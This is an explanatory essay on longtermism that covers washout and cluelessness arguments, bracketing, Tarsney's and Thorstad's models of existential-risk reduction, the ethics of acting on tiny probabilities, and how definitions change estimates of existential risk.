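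This is small, but whether it is negligible depends on how many lives are at stake. If a trillion lives are at stake, a $100,000 donation would need at least a 1 in 430,000 chance of making the decisive difference over the first 10,000 years to save even one life in expectation, which is hard to believe. With ten thousand trillion lives at stake, a chance of about 1 in 4 billion would be enough. The third argument is therefore very strong if the chance of interruption stays high, and much less certain if it falls. Christian Tarsney models this question in more detail.

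Schwitzgebel would not use billion-year effects even to break ties between acts that are otherwise equally good. He argues that thinking about them takes effort, may encourage grandiose or callous reasoning, and adds errors to decisions that people could make without it. Greaves and MacAskill, by contrast, advise judging acts mainly by their long-run effects and using short-run effects as tie-breakers.

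### A billion years and a hundred years

None of these arguments is a reason to stop worrying about a catastrophe in this century. Schwitzgebel says a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over the next thousand years. He also supports much of what longtermists recommend about AI and climate change, for the sake of our grandchildren and, more tentatively, people living six hundred years from now. But he thinks forecasts over a thousand years are very difficult. A medieval scholar would have struggled to predict the effects of new farming methods or the Catholic Church's policies.

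He believes that distant effects should stop influencing decisions at some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, but he does not say when. If the world's population stayed at 10 billion and people lived for 80 years, the ten trillion later lives in the earlier example would all begin within about 80,000 years. A cut-off at 10,000 years would exclude most of them, and one at a million years would include them all. The washout arguments are a good reply to someone who justifies a project by its effects on the next billion years, but they do not settle whether effects over the next 80,000 years should count.

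### Whether extinction is an exception

Longtermists often reply that extinction is different because it is permanent. Most effects of an act may fade or become unpredictable, but if humanity dies out in 2050, there will still be no people in the year one billion. People should therefore be able to influence the very distant future by preventing extinction now.

This is correct about extinction but not about survival, because humanity can be saved in 2050 and still die out in 2150. In an earlier blog post, Schwitzgebel pointed out that humanity could not survive a million years with a 1% risk of extinction each century. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) answers that the risk might fall. People could spread to other star systems, so that no single disaster would reach everyone, or a friendly and very powerful AI could prevent people from doing serious harm.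 In the comments on Chappell's post, Schwitzgebel conceded that a credence of about 1% in such long-term survival might be reasonable. That would only divide the value at stake by a hundred, so he could not rely on this argument alone.

His main answer is that we can know an effect is permanent without knowing whether it is good. Even if we were certain that an act would cause people to exist in a billion years, we would need to know whether the world would be better with them than with whatever might take their place. He allows an exception for an act that would destroy the Earth entirely, because it would be reasonable to expect a worse future after that, although someone might still worry that future lives would have been miserable.

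Chappell finds this degree of doubt excessive. He thinks knowledge, wealth and good institutions generally help humanity solve its problems, and that anyone who expects them to do harm in the long run needs to explain why. He compares rejecting them merely because one can imagine a bad outcome to refusing to save a drowning child because the child might grow up to be another Hitler. He also questions whether humanity would learn from a nuclear war, noting that governments were not investing seriously in preventing pandemics even after two years of COVID-19. Schwitzgebel replies that increased power is not obviously safe, since the technology that makes people more capable than they were in the seventeenth century has probably also increased the risk of extinction.

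Chappell is more convincing about the next few centuries, since we have at least some experience of what wealth and knowledge do. The same presumption is much harder to justify for a billion years, but Schwitzgebel has not shown that it should count for nothing. The stories about dolphins and nuclear war differ in many ways from the story in which humanity survives and flourishes, so they do not cancel it exactly. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Schwitzgebel accepts Greaves's answer to Lenman for a finite future and suggests that his own stories may be cases of complex cluelessness. If they are, we don't know how to weigh them against the case for survival, so we can't conclude that the two sides are equal.

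### Malaria nets also have distant effects

The critics argue that because nobody can tell whether preventing extinction would improve the very distant future, people should concentrate on effects they can foresee, such as saving children from malaria. But saving a child also changes who will be born, how large the population will be, and perhaps how quickly people develop dangerous technologies. If ignorance of distant effects is a reason not to fund work on preventing extinction, it seems to be an equally good reason not to buy malaria nets.

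Giving less weight to people the later they live would avoid this objection only if the discount were unacceptably large. A small yearly discount would barely reduce the weight of a larger population's effects over the next fifty years, which are already hard to evaluate. A discount large enough to exclude those effects would also exclude the harm in a case Chappell imagines, where people burn all the planet's fossil fuels for their own benefit, knowing that the damage will appear only after two centuries. Schwitzgebel agrees that ignoring such harm would be going too far.

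Saying that unknown effects cancel out does not help either, unless they are symmetrical. Symmetry is plausible for the chance that a rescued child is the ancestor of a tyrant, but not for population growth. A critic who wants to conclude that we should act for the present therefore needs another premise to explain why effects that might be larger than the ones we can foresee should not influence our choice.

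### Unawareness

In the cases so far, the people choosing knew what the possible effects were. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people are usually unaware of many of the effects their choices could have. *CFP* (2026), a call for critiques of his work from the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, summarises his conclusion that our evidence about the long-run consequences of our actions is too coarse for comparing options. On this view, both precise estimates and informal best guesses should be severely indeterminate. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone, wherever and whenever they live, then has no justified view about which of two acts does more good.

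A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that in all the outcomes you have thought of, act A is better than act B by 10 units on average. There is also a probability *u* of something you have not thought of, in which case the average difference could be anywhere between 100 units in favour of A and 100 in favour of B. At worst, the expected advantage of A is

10(1 − *u*) − 100*u*,

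which is positive only if *u* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who cannot rule out a 10% chance of a relevant surprise cannot say that A is better. For decisions that affect the next billion years, 10% seems low.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al. (2025) use the same idea against Greaves and MacAskill, who had argued that efforts to reduce the danger from AI would save more than 0.001 lives per $100 on every credence in any reasonable range. Kollin et al. think this is far too confident. They argue that the range should be wide because nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to possibilities people have not thought of, and because efforts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, research on dangerous viruses might help someone make a weapon, and public warnings might give malicious people ideas.

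A critic can object to how far the calculation above lets the unknown possibilities favour B. If you have no idea what the surprise would be, it might seem reasonable to assume that it is as likely to favour A as B. The average contribution of *u* would then be zero, and A would remain better. Greaves gives the same answer to simple cluelessness, and DiGiovanni's argument needs a reason to reject it here. One possible reason is that past surprises have not been symmetrical. For example, people developing a new technology may be especially likely to overlook its harms. But if we know that, we know something about the unknown possibilities and can allow for it.

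Another objection is that the evidence for preferring an act can be indirect. According to *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026), DiGiovanni requires that someone who prefers an act have grounds for thinking that an idealised agent who could add up all the consequences would judge it better. The essay argues that these grounds can be indirect. A patient can have good reason to think a fully informed doctor would recommend a drug even if she does not know how it works. But her reason is usually that similar patients recovered, and nobody has a record of acts whose consequences over a billion years turned out well. Indirect evidence may be good enough for the next fifty years but of no use for the distant future.

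A more practical reply is that agents who act on their best guesses do better than those who treat their options as incomparable. *The learning trap* describes this reply and then tests it with simulated agents. Acting on a guess can also teach people things they would not learn by waiting. This is a good reason to try things whose results will be visible within a few years, but a weaker reason to trust guesses about results that nobody will ever be able to check.

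DiGiovanni's work prompted an essay competition in August 2026, which attracted 76 entries. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* reports that the judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds. Their response is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, since all three had already argued for similar conclusions.

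If the argument from unawareness succeeds, distributing malaria nets is no better justified than trying to prevent extinction. The argument also does not show that people should do nothing, because doing nothing has consequences nobody has thought of too.

### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues propose a way to favour the nets without claiming to know their total effects. Under this approach, which they call "bracketing", people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and choose based on the rest.

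Their example compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The values are invented.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Later generations, if resources run out | Later generations, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor pays to grant a wish, resources have a 30% chance of running out, and the expected total is 1 − 30 + 35, or 6. If she pays for nets, the population increases, and that probability could be anything from 30% to 80%. The total then lies between 15 and −60, which could be better or worse than 6. If she sets aside the later generations, the nets score 10 and the wish scores 1, so she should buy the nets.

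This does not mean that later generations matter less. Under bracketing, a donor should include them whenever she can tell which act would be better for them. She should also set aside effects on people now alive if she cannot tell whether those effects are good or bad, so bracketing has no fixed cutoff date.

The simplest way to apply the idea is to set aside each person for whom the comparison is unclear, but Kollin and colleagues show that this can favour an option that is certain to produce less in total. Suppose option A gives Clara 1 unit and gives 10 units to either David or Emma, depending on an event of completely unknown probability. Option B gives Clara nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of David and Emma would get nothing under A. Nobody can say which option is better for David or for Emma. Setting both aside leaves only Clara's 1 unit, which favours A. Yet B produces 20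 units whatever happens, and A produces only 11.

They therefore prefer a version that looks at groups. It finds each group of people for whom the comparison is clear but would become unclear if anyone else were added. If all these groups favour the same option, or at least none favours the other, the rule selects that option. In the example with Clara, the comparison is clear for all three people together, so the rule correctly selects B. In the charity example, the only such group is the two children, and it favours the nets.

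### Objections to bracketing

Even the improved rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose three options affect two people, and the benefit to the second depends on another event of unknown probability.

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

How A compares with B is unclear for the second person, so the comparison depends on the first person, and A is better. B is better than C for the same reason. But C produces a greater total than A whether or not the event happens, so C is better than A. Someone who starts with A might then pay a little to exchange it for C, a little more to exchange C for B, and more again to get back to A. Kollin and colleagues answer that she should compare whole plans in advance and begin by rejecting any plan clearly worse than another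 in total. This rules out paying to end up back at A, which is clearly worse than keeping A from the start. They admit that their rule for sequences of choices may not work well when people can gather new information along the way.

It is also hard to decide what to put into groups. Almost any act changes who will be born. The happy people who would exist only if a donor bought nets form a group that counts in favour of buying them. Those who would exist only if she chose the alternative form a group that counts against it. If the rule counts these people separately, its groups will often conflict and it will not settle which act to choose. Kollin and colleagues suggest that it might be better to group regions of space and time instead of persons. That could avoid the conflict, because a donor who cannot tell which act would make a future region happier can set the region aside. But it seems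 odd that the right choice should depend on how one divides up space and time, since what matters morally is what happens to the people there.

Brian Hedden has raised a more basic objection to principles of this kind. He argues that when two options are incomparable for someone, the reasons on each side do not balance exactly, so a further reason, such as a guaranteed benefit to another person, need not settle the choice as it would settle a tie. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes what he needs to prove. They hold that if a donor cannot tell which option is better for someone, she has no reason to choose either for that person's sake.

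This view is coherent, but it changes the justification for buying nets. A donor who follows the rule has no grounds for expecting her choice to make the world better overall. She buys nets because she owes something to the children she can help, and not knowing how her choice affects everyone else does not cancel this obligation. Many people would agree with her. Someone who wants only to produce the best total consequences has less reason to agree, and would have to treat effects that may be very large as if they were zero.

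Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term effects over far-future ones, because people are generally more clueless about the latter. It does not necessarily favour malaria nets over work on existential risk, because many existential catastrophes would kill people who are alive now, and those deaths still count even if later generations are set aside. The case for a particular precaution then depends on whether it clearly reduces the danger. Looking for asteroids probably does, while cutting nuclear arsenals may or may not, for the reasons that Kollin and colleagues give.

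Bracketing often gives no verdict when a precaution does clearly help. The earlier example compared a health programme that would certainly save 1,000 people with a precaution against a catastrophe that has a wide range of possible probabilities. The health programme is clearly better for a group made up of those 1,000 people and some others. The precaution is clearly better for a group containing nearly everyone else, because it slightly reduces each person's risk at every probability in the range. Since a different option is better for each group, bracketing leaves the two unranked, just as the range of probabilities did.

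## Weighing a very large future against fading predictability

An act's foreseeable effects may fade with time, but the future could be enormous. Which matters more depends on how quickly the effects fade and how large the future is. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney calculated how quickly the effects would have to fade before a donor did more good by helping people now. David Thorstad has used a similar model to argue that if the world is very dangerous, making one century safer may be worth less than people expect.

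### A million dollars for health or for safety

Tarsney imagines a foundation with a million dollars to spend. It could fund public health programmes in poor countries. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. Tarsney counts each life saved as 30 years of healthy life, so this option is worth 10,000 healthy life-years. Or the foundation could fund research on new pathogens, which would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

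To estimate how slightly, he assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for those thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the hours humanity will work in that time. Two trillionths of one percentage point is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion.

This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because Tarsney wants to test longtermism on unfavourable assumptions. The first researchers on a neglected problem probably achieve more than later ones. He also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That implies a reduction of at least 1 in 10 million for each million dollars, five million times the pessimistic estimate.

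Tarsney counts only benefits that arrive after the first thousand years. Events after that point can cancel the difference the research made. A new catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the research saved, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere to take its place. After either event, the state of the world no longer depends on whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at a constant rate of *r* per year, the probability that the difference lasts *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

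### If humanity stays on Earth

In the simpler version of the model, humanity never leaves the solar system, and its survival is worth the same amount, *v*, every year. Let *p* be the increase in the chance of survival. The expected benefit in year *t* is then *p* × *v* × e^(−*rt*). Adding this up over all future years gives

*p* × *v* / *r*,

because 1/*r* is the average number of years that the difference lasts.

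Tarsney puts *v* at 6 billion healthy life-years a year, roughly today's level. With his *p*, the research is worth 0.00012 healthy life-years a year, or about an hour of one person's life. To match the health programme's 10,000 healthy life-years, the difference would have to last about 83 million years on average. The research therefore beats the health programme only if *r* is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 83 million a year. Tarsney considers this very demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it even before counting any catastrophes. Even if *r* were zero, the total could not exceed 60,000 healthy life-years, because he assumes the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable after 500 million years.

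But the formula is just as sensitive to *p* and *v* as it is to *r*. If a million dollars bought a 1 in 10 billion increase in the chance of survival, and the future civilisation contained a hundred times as much value as today's, the break-even rate would be 0.006 a year, so the difference would have to last only about 170 years on average. With these numbers, the objection that effects fade quickly is no stronger than the objection that the research would achieve very little in the first place, and nobody has good evidence about either.

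### If humanity settles other stars

In the other version, people start to settle other star systems in a thousand years, spreading in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The average star supports 300 million people, and the number of stars reached grows with the cube of the time since they set out. The calculation then adds up *t*³ × e^(−*rt*) over all future years, which gives 6/*r*⁴. Fading still outpaces growth eventually, since an exponential shrinks faster than a cube grows, but halving *r* now multiplies the benefit by 16 instead of 2.

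These are the expected benefits of the research in healthy life-years, to compare with 10,000 from the health programme.

| Rate of cancelling events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 in a million a year | 120 | 470 billion |

The break-even rate is 0.000135, or about 1 in 7,400 a year. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably lower but considers a higher one reasonable speculation. Because of the fourth power, making *p* ten thousand times larger raises the break-even rate only about tenfold, so an error in *p* matters much less here. An error in *r* matters far more, and *r* is the quantity he finds hardest to estimate. He is reasonably confident that it is below 1 in 100 a year, but sees no clear reason to rule out 1 in 10²⁰.

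At the break-even rate, 99% of this benefit would arrive within about 75,000 years of the first settlements, and at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, within about a million years. Washout arguments about effects a billion years away therefore don't apply to most of it. Tarsney does assume in the model that survival is good on average. He concedes that civilisations might drift between good and terrible conditions, which could bring the average close to zero, but he thinks an almost exact balance would be an unlikely coincidence.

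### Why a safe century may be worth only a century

Tarsney treats the danger in the next thousand years separately from the danger afterwards. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) begins with a model in which the risk is the same in every century. Thorstad credits this model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the risk of extinction in each is *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

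*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If someone removed all of this century's risk and left later risks alone, every term would lose one factor of (1 − *r*), and the total would rise to *v*/*r*. The gain is

*v*/*r* − *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*.

So complete safety for a century adds the value of one century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.1%. Removing a fraction *f* of the risk adds *fv*. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but makes the future worth less (four centuries at 20%, compared with 999 at 0.1%), and these two effects cancel exactly. The result also follows from Tarsney's formula, because removing a fraction *f* of the risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*, and *fr* × *v*/*r* is *fv*.

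A programme that cuts existential risk by a fixed number of percentage points is less valuable when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20%. People who want more spending on existential risk often emphasise how high the risk is, but in this model a higher risk either fails to strengthen their case or weakens it.

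At 6 billion healthy life-years a year, the value of a century, *v*, is still 600 billion, so removing a millionth of this century's risk would be worth 600,000 healthy life-years. Achieving the same benefit through Tarsney's health programme would cost $60 million. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable at present, but he denies some longtermists' claim that it is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease.

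His result changes if later centuries are worth more than this one. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of this century's value.

| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

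Growth makes every programme more valuable, but it helps least where the risk is high. Spreading the reduction over time doesn't help much either. For example, lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would add five-ninths of a century's value.

### A brief dangerous period

Very high estimates of present risk are compatible with a very large benefit from reducing it if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has acquired the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Suppose the risk is *r* in each of the next *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower level, *s*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of reaching the safe period by *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1). The safe period is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, so the gain is roughly

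*fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*,

plus a benefit of less than *fv* during the dangerous centuries. The next table gives the total gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk when that risk is 20%.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
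| 0.01% | 160*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

Both parts of the assumption are necessary. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. For one, the danger lasts a weekend and a long life may follow, so it makes sense to spend heavily on safety. The other faces the danger for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and might as well enjoy the time left.

One reason to expect the danger to pass is that humanity may become wiser. Sagan and Ord both hope so, but Thorstad complains that they say little about how it would happen. He accepts that governments may cooperate more and plan further ahead, but doubts that this would be enough. For example, a world government would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as some large countries have now, and so at most twenty times the reason to reduce the danger. But a fall from 20% to 0.1% is a factor of 200.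 This comparison is loose, because a government with twenty times the reason to act might reduce the danger by much more or much less than a factor of twenty.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model (2020) offers a more precise mechanism. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some assumptions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. But in the model the danger comes from consumption, as with carbon emissions, whereas most of the feared danger from AI and engineered viruses comes from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies divide their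 spending in the best way, but in practice each country would prefer others to pay for safety.

Spreading into space, as Chappell suggests, would protect people well against asteroids and volcanoes. However, Ord puts the risk from all natural causes combined at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, a tiny part of his estimate of total existential risk. A colony on Mars might not be safe from hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease. Settlements many light-years apart would have more warning, but only after thousands of years of expansion.

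Thorstad sets aside Chappell's other possibility, that AI itself ends the dangerous period, because he thinks it needs a separate discussion. This is a large omission, because if Ord is right that much of the danger comes from a single transition to advanced AI, the risk should fall once people have survived it. But powerful AI might keep producing new dangers.

In 2022 Thorstad called the assumption of a brief dangerous period "probably false". The later paper says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive, which is easier to defend. Even if nobody has given a good reason to expect the risk to fall, it may not stay constant. The claim that it will also needs an argument, because a constant risk of 20% per century would leave humanity about a 1% chance of surviving another 2,000 years.

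Someone who is unsure which model is right can average the two. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7*v*, or 17 times what it would be worth if she were certain that the risk was constant. Nearly all of that value comes from the model she gives a 10% chance.

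*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, uses uncertainty differently. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Nicholas Stern's estimate of a 0.1% annual extinction risk is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the average chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, because the chance is almost zero at the higher rate and 37% at the lower. A constant annual risk of 0.017% would give the same average. Uncertainty therefore makes the future more valuable than it would be at the midpoint of the two rates. But it doesn't make a proportional reduction in this century's risk more valuable. If the risk is constant, removing a tenth of it is worth 0.1*v* at either rate, so not knowing which rate is right doesn't change that value. Uncertainty makes the programme more valuable only if the programme removes a fixed number of percentage points,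 or if later risk might be lower than present risk.

### How unlikely possibilities come to dominate

In Tarsney's model *p* does not depend on later risk, so uncertainty about *r* has a very large effect. He suggests that it would be overconfident to put the chance of settling the stars below 1 in 1,000. He suggests the same minimum for the chance that, if that happens, cancelling events occur at a rate of one in a million a year or lower. If both chances are 1 in 1,000, their joint probability is one in a million. Multiplying that by the 470 billion healthy life-years in the earlier table gives 470,000, or 47 times the benefit of the health programme.

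He then adds a one in a million chance that future people surround stars with computers running simulated minds, so that each star supports the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives. This raises the expected benefit to at least 1.6 × 10¹⁵ healthy life-years. One of the paper's reviewers thought the probability of this scenario might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case it would add almost nothing. Tarsney considers that estimate overconfident but admits that the evidence does not settle the matter. The comparison with the health programme can therefore depend on which of the two probabilities one accepts, and no forecasting record could test either.

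On Tarsney's cautious assumptions, the advantage of the research could depend on a combination of events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Choices like this are often called "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth any earthly sacrifice. On more favourable assumptions, including a *p* of 1 in 10 million, the relevant probability might be 10⁻⁸ or more. Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds up well if people simply maximise expected value, but that the case for it may depend on being willing to act on very small probabilities.

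### Whether tiny probabilities should guide action

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering exchanges that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange seems well worth making. After 50,000 of them, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

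Any theory of such choices must be "reckless", be "timid", or reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. A timid theory implies that at some point no gain, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Rejecting transitivity leads to the same circular exchanges that are a problem for bracketing.

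Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) makes the timid proposal that people ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. He traces the idea to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. With a threshold of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), for instance, the foundation could ignore any outcome with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

Beckstead and Thomas object that whether an outcome falls below the probability threshold depends on how finely one describes it. A 50% chance of ten more happy years is far above any reasonable threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and nobody should ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small probability at each end, except to break ties. The revised view no longer depends on how finely outcomes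 are described, but it is still timid.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also causes problems when many people contribute to the same result. Tarsney's 1 in 50 trillion is one grant's share of an effort that would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. If the threshold were one in a trillion, every foundation could ignore its own share, although half a trillion such grants would together make a difference nobody thinks negligible. Monton's followers could apply the threshold to the whole effort, but a single foundation does not control what the others do. In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (which has an online *Summary*), Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism can survive even if people discount small probabilities.

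Timidity also has drawbacks, whatever the reason for adopting it. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer changes it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99 times in 100 and 999 people the other time. This is clearly an improvement. She repeats the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After a thousand changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an immense number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final machine must be better than the first. But a timid theory can imply that no number of extra lives makes up for the chance of success falling from 10% to 9.9%.

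The most natural explanation of timidity is that value has an upper limit. The importance of helping people on Earth might then depend on what has happened in distant galaxies. If enough good things had already happened there, total value would be close to the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly increase it. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, and show that timid theories without a fixed limit have a similar problem.

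Hayden Wilkinson defends taking gambles at long odds in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), where "fanaticism" means roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. One of his arguments concerns someone who cares about the total amount of good in the history of the world but does not know how much there was in ancient India. Her uncertainty may be so wide that the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. It is then hard to justify refusing the gamble. But if she rejects fanaticism, she would refuse it once she learned how much good there was in ancient India, whatever the amount. She would then be taking a gamble that she knows she would refuse if she learned more history.

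Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines this argument and the one about distant galaxies, and finds neither persuasive as it stands. The general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism too. More limited versions support it, but Russell thinks every consistent position is strange.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, above any certain finite one. A foundation that followed such a theory could not rely on Tarsney's calculation alone, because he assumes the future is finite. It would have to ask which grant was more likely to produce infinite value, and the number of healthy life-years would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas are unsure how much this would change ordinary decisions, but it would greatly change the reasons for them.

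Tarsney has developed a compromise that lets people ignore small probabilities in some situations but not in others. Whether they may do so depends, as in Wilkinson's example, on how uncertain they are about the good and bad things in the world that they cannot affect. The greater this uncertainty, the fewer long shots they may refuse. Tarsney thinks the uncertainty is probably great enough that the foundation must choose the research if the research has the higher expected value. But he calls the case borderline and says other reasonable estimates of the probabilities could reverse this conclusion.

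## How grouping dangers as existential risks changes what seems possible to do

The category "existential risk" groups dangers by the worst outcome they could have, even though their causes, their remedies and the evidence about them have little in common. A family could similarly group fire, flood and missed mortgage payments as ways to lose its house. The grouping helps the family decide how much insurance to buy or how much to save, but each danger still needs its own preventive measures, since a smoke alarm doesn't help with mortgage payments.

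| Danger | Main evidence for its probability | A direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Telescope counts and known orbits | Find the asteroid early and push it off course |
| Engineered pandemic | Past epidemics, a few accidents and attacks, judgement | Safer laboratories, early detection, vaccines |
| Loss of control of AI | Models with disputed premises, judgement | Test systems before release, or don't build them |

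Grouping dangers as existential risks helps a donor compare how much each one threatens everyone. It misleads when people apply a claim about the whole group to each member. Ord's total of about 1 in 6 for the next hundred years comes mostly from AI and engineered pandemics, and leaving asteroids out would not visibly change it. Someone who supports an asteroid survey because existential risk is 1 in 6 is using the wrong number. A sceptic who opposes the survey because estimates of existential risk are guesswork is also mistaken, because the estimates for asteroids are quite good. Anyone who claims that nobody can reliably estimate these probabilities therefore needs a separate argument for each danger.

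### Where the severity line falls

Even for a single danger, the probability depends on how bad an event has to be before it counts. Seth Baum makes this point in the summary he wrote for GCRI. Some researchers set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation and others at human extinction. In either case the estimate needs two parts:

*P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂,

where *P*₁ is the probability that the initial event happens and *P*₂ is the probability that its severity then exceeds the chosen minimum.

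Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war this century is 40%.

| Minimum severity | Chance that a war is at least this bad | Probability this century |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies | 30% | 12% |
| Civilisation collapses | 5% | 2% |
| Everyone dies | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The highest figure is 300 times the lowest, although all three describe the same war. As with estimates of the risk from AI, people who report different figures may disagree only about the definition.

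Under definitions that require a permanent loss, nobody knows how severe a catastrophe must be to count as existential. Suppose a war has a 2% chance of killing more than 90% of humanity and a 0.2% chance of killing more than 99%. *P*₂ is 2% if civilisation could never recover from the first loss, but 0.2% if it could recover from anything short of the second. Someone who finds these two possibilities equally likely should use the average, 1.1%. We can't tell from history which is right, because civilisation has never had to recover from either loss.

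The definition of existential risk also affects which precautions seem worthwhile. Suppose stored food would save a billion people after a nuclear war, but some people would survive without it. Storing food would not reduce existential risk if the term covers only extinction, but it may be one of the best precautions available if the term also covers the collapse of civilisation. A government that cares about the billion people has no reason to let the definition decide whether it stores food.

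The formula also shows two ways to reduce the danger. Better communication between nuclear powers might lower *P*₁, while food stores might lower *P*₂. Unlike research on *P*₁, research on *P*₂ is mostly about how survivors would cope. It is also complicated by how fast a catastrophe unfolds and by the possibility that a second one begins before the first is over.

### Dividing a category changes its judged probability

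The way people describe a danger can change how likely it seems, even when the definition stays the same. In the classic experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, 1978) showed people a diagram of possible reasons a car won't start and asked how many of every 100 such failures each cause would account for. Some saw six named causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". Others saw the diagram with three of the named causes missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers, here as percentages.

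| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | Shorter diagram (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 |

The people with the shorter diagram should have counted the three missing causes under "all other problems", which would have raised that category to 46.8%. They gave it 14% and divided most of the difference among the causes listed. Car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did only slightly better. They gave it 21.5%, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full diagram implied 44.1%. The groups of mechanics were small, with 16 and 13 people. Another study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less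 biased but still did not adjust fully.

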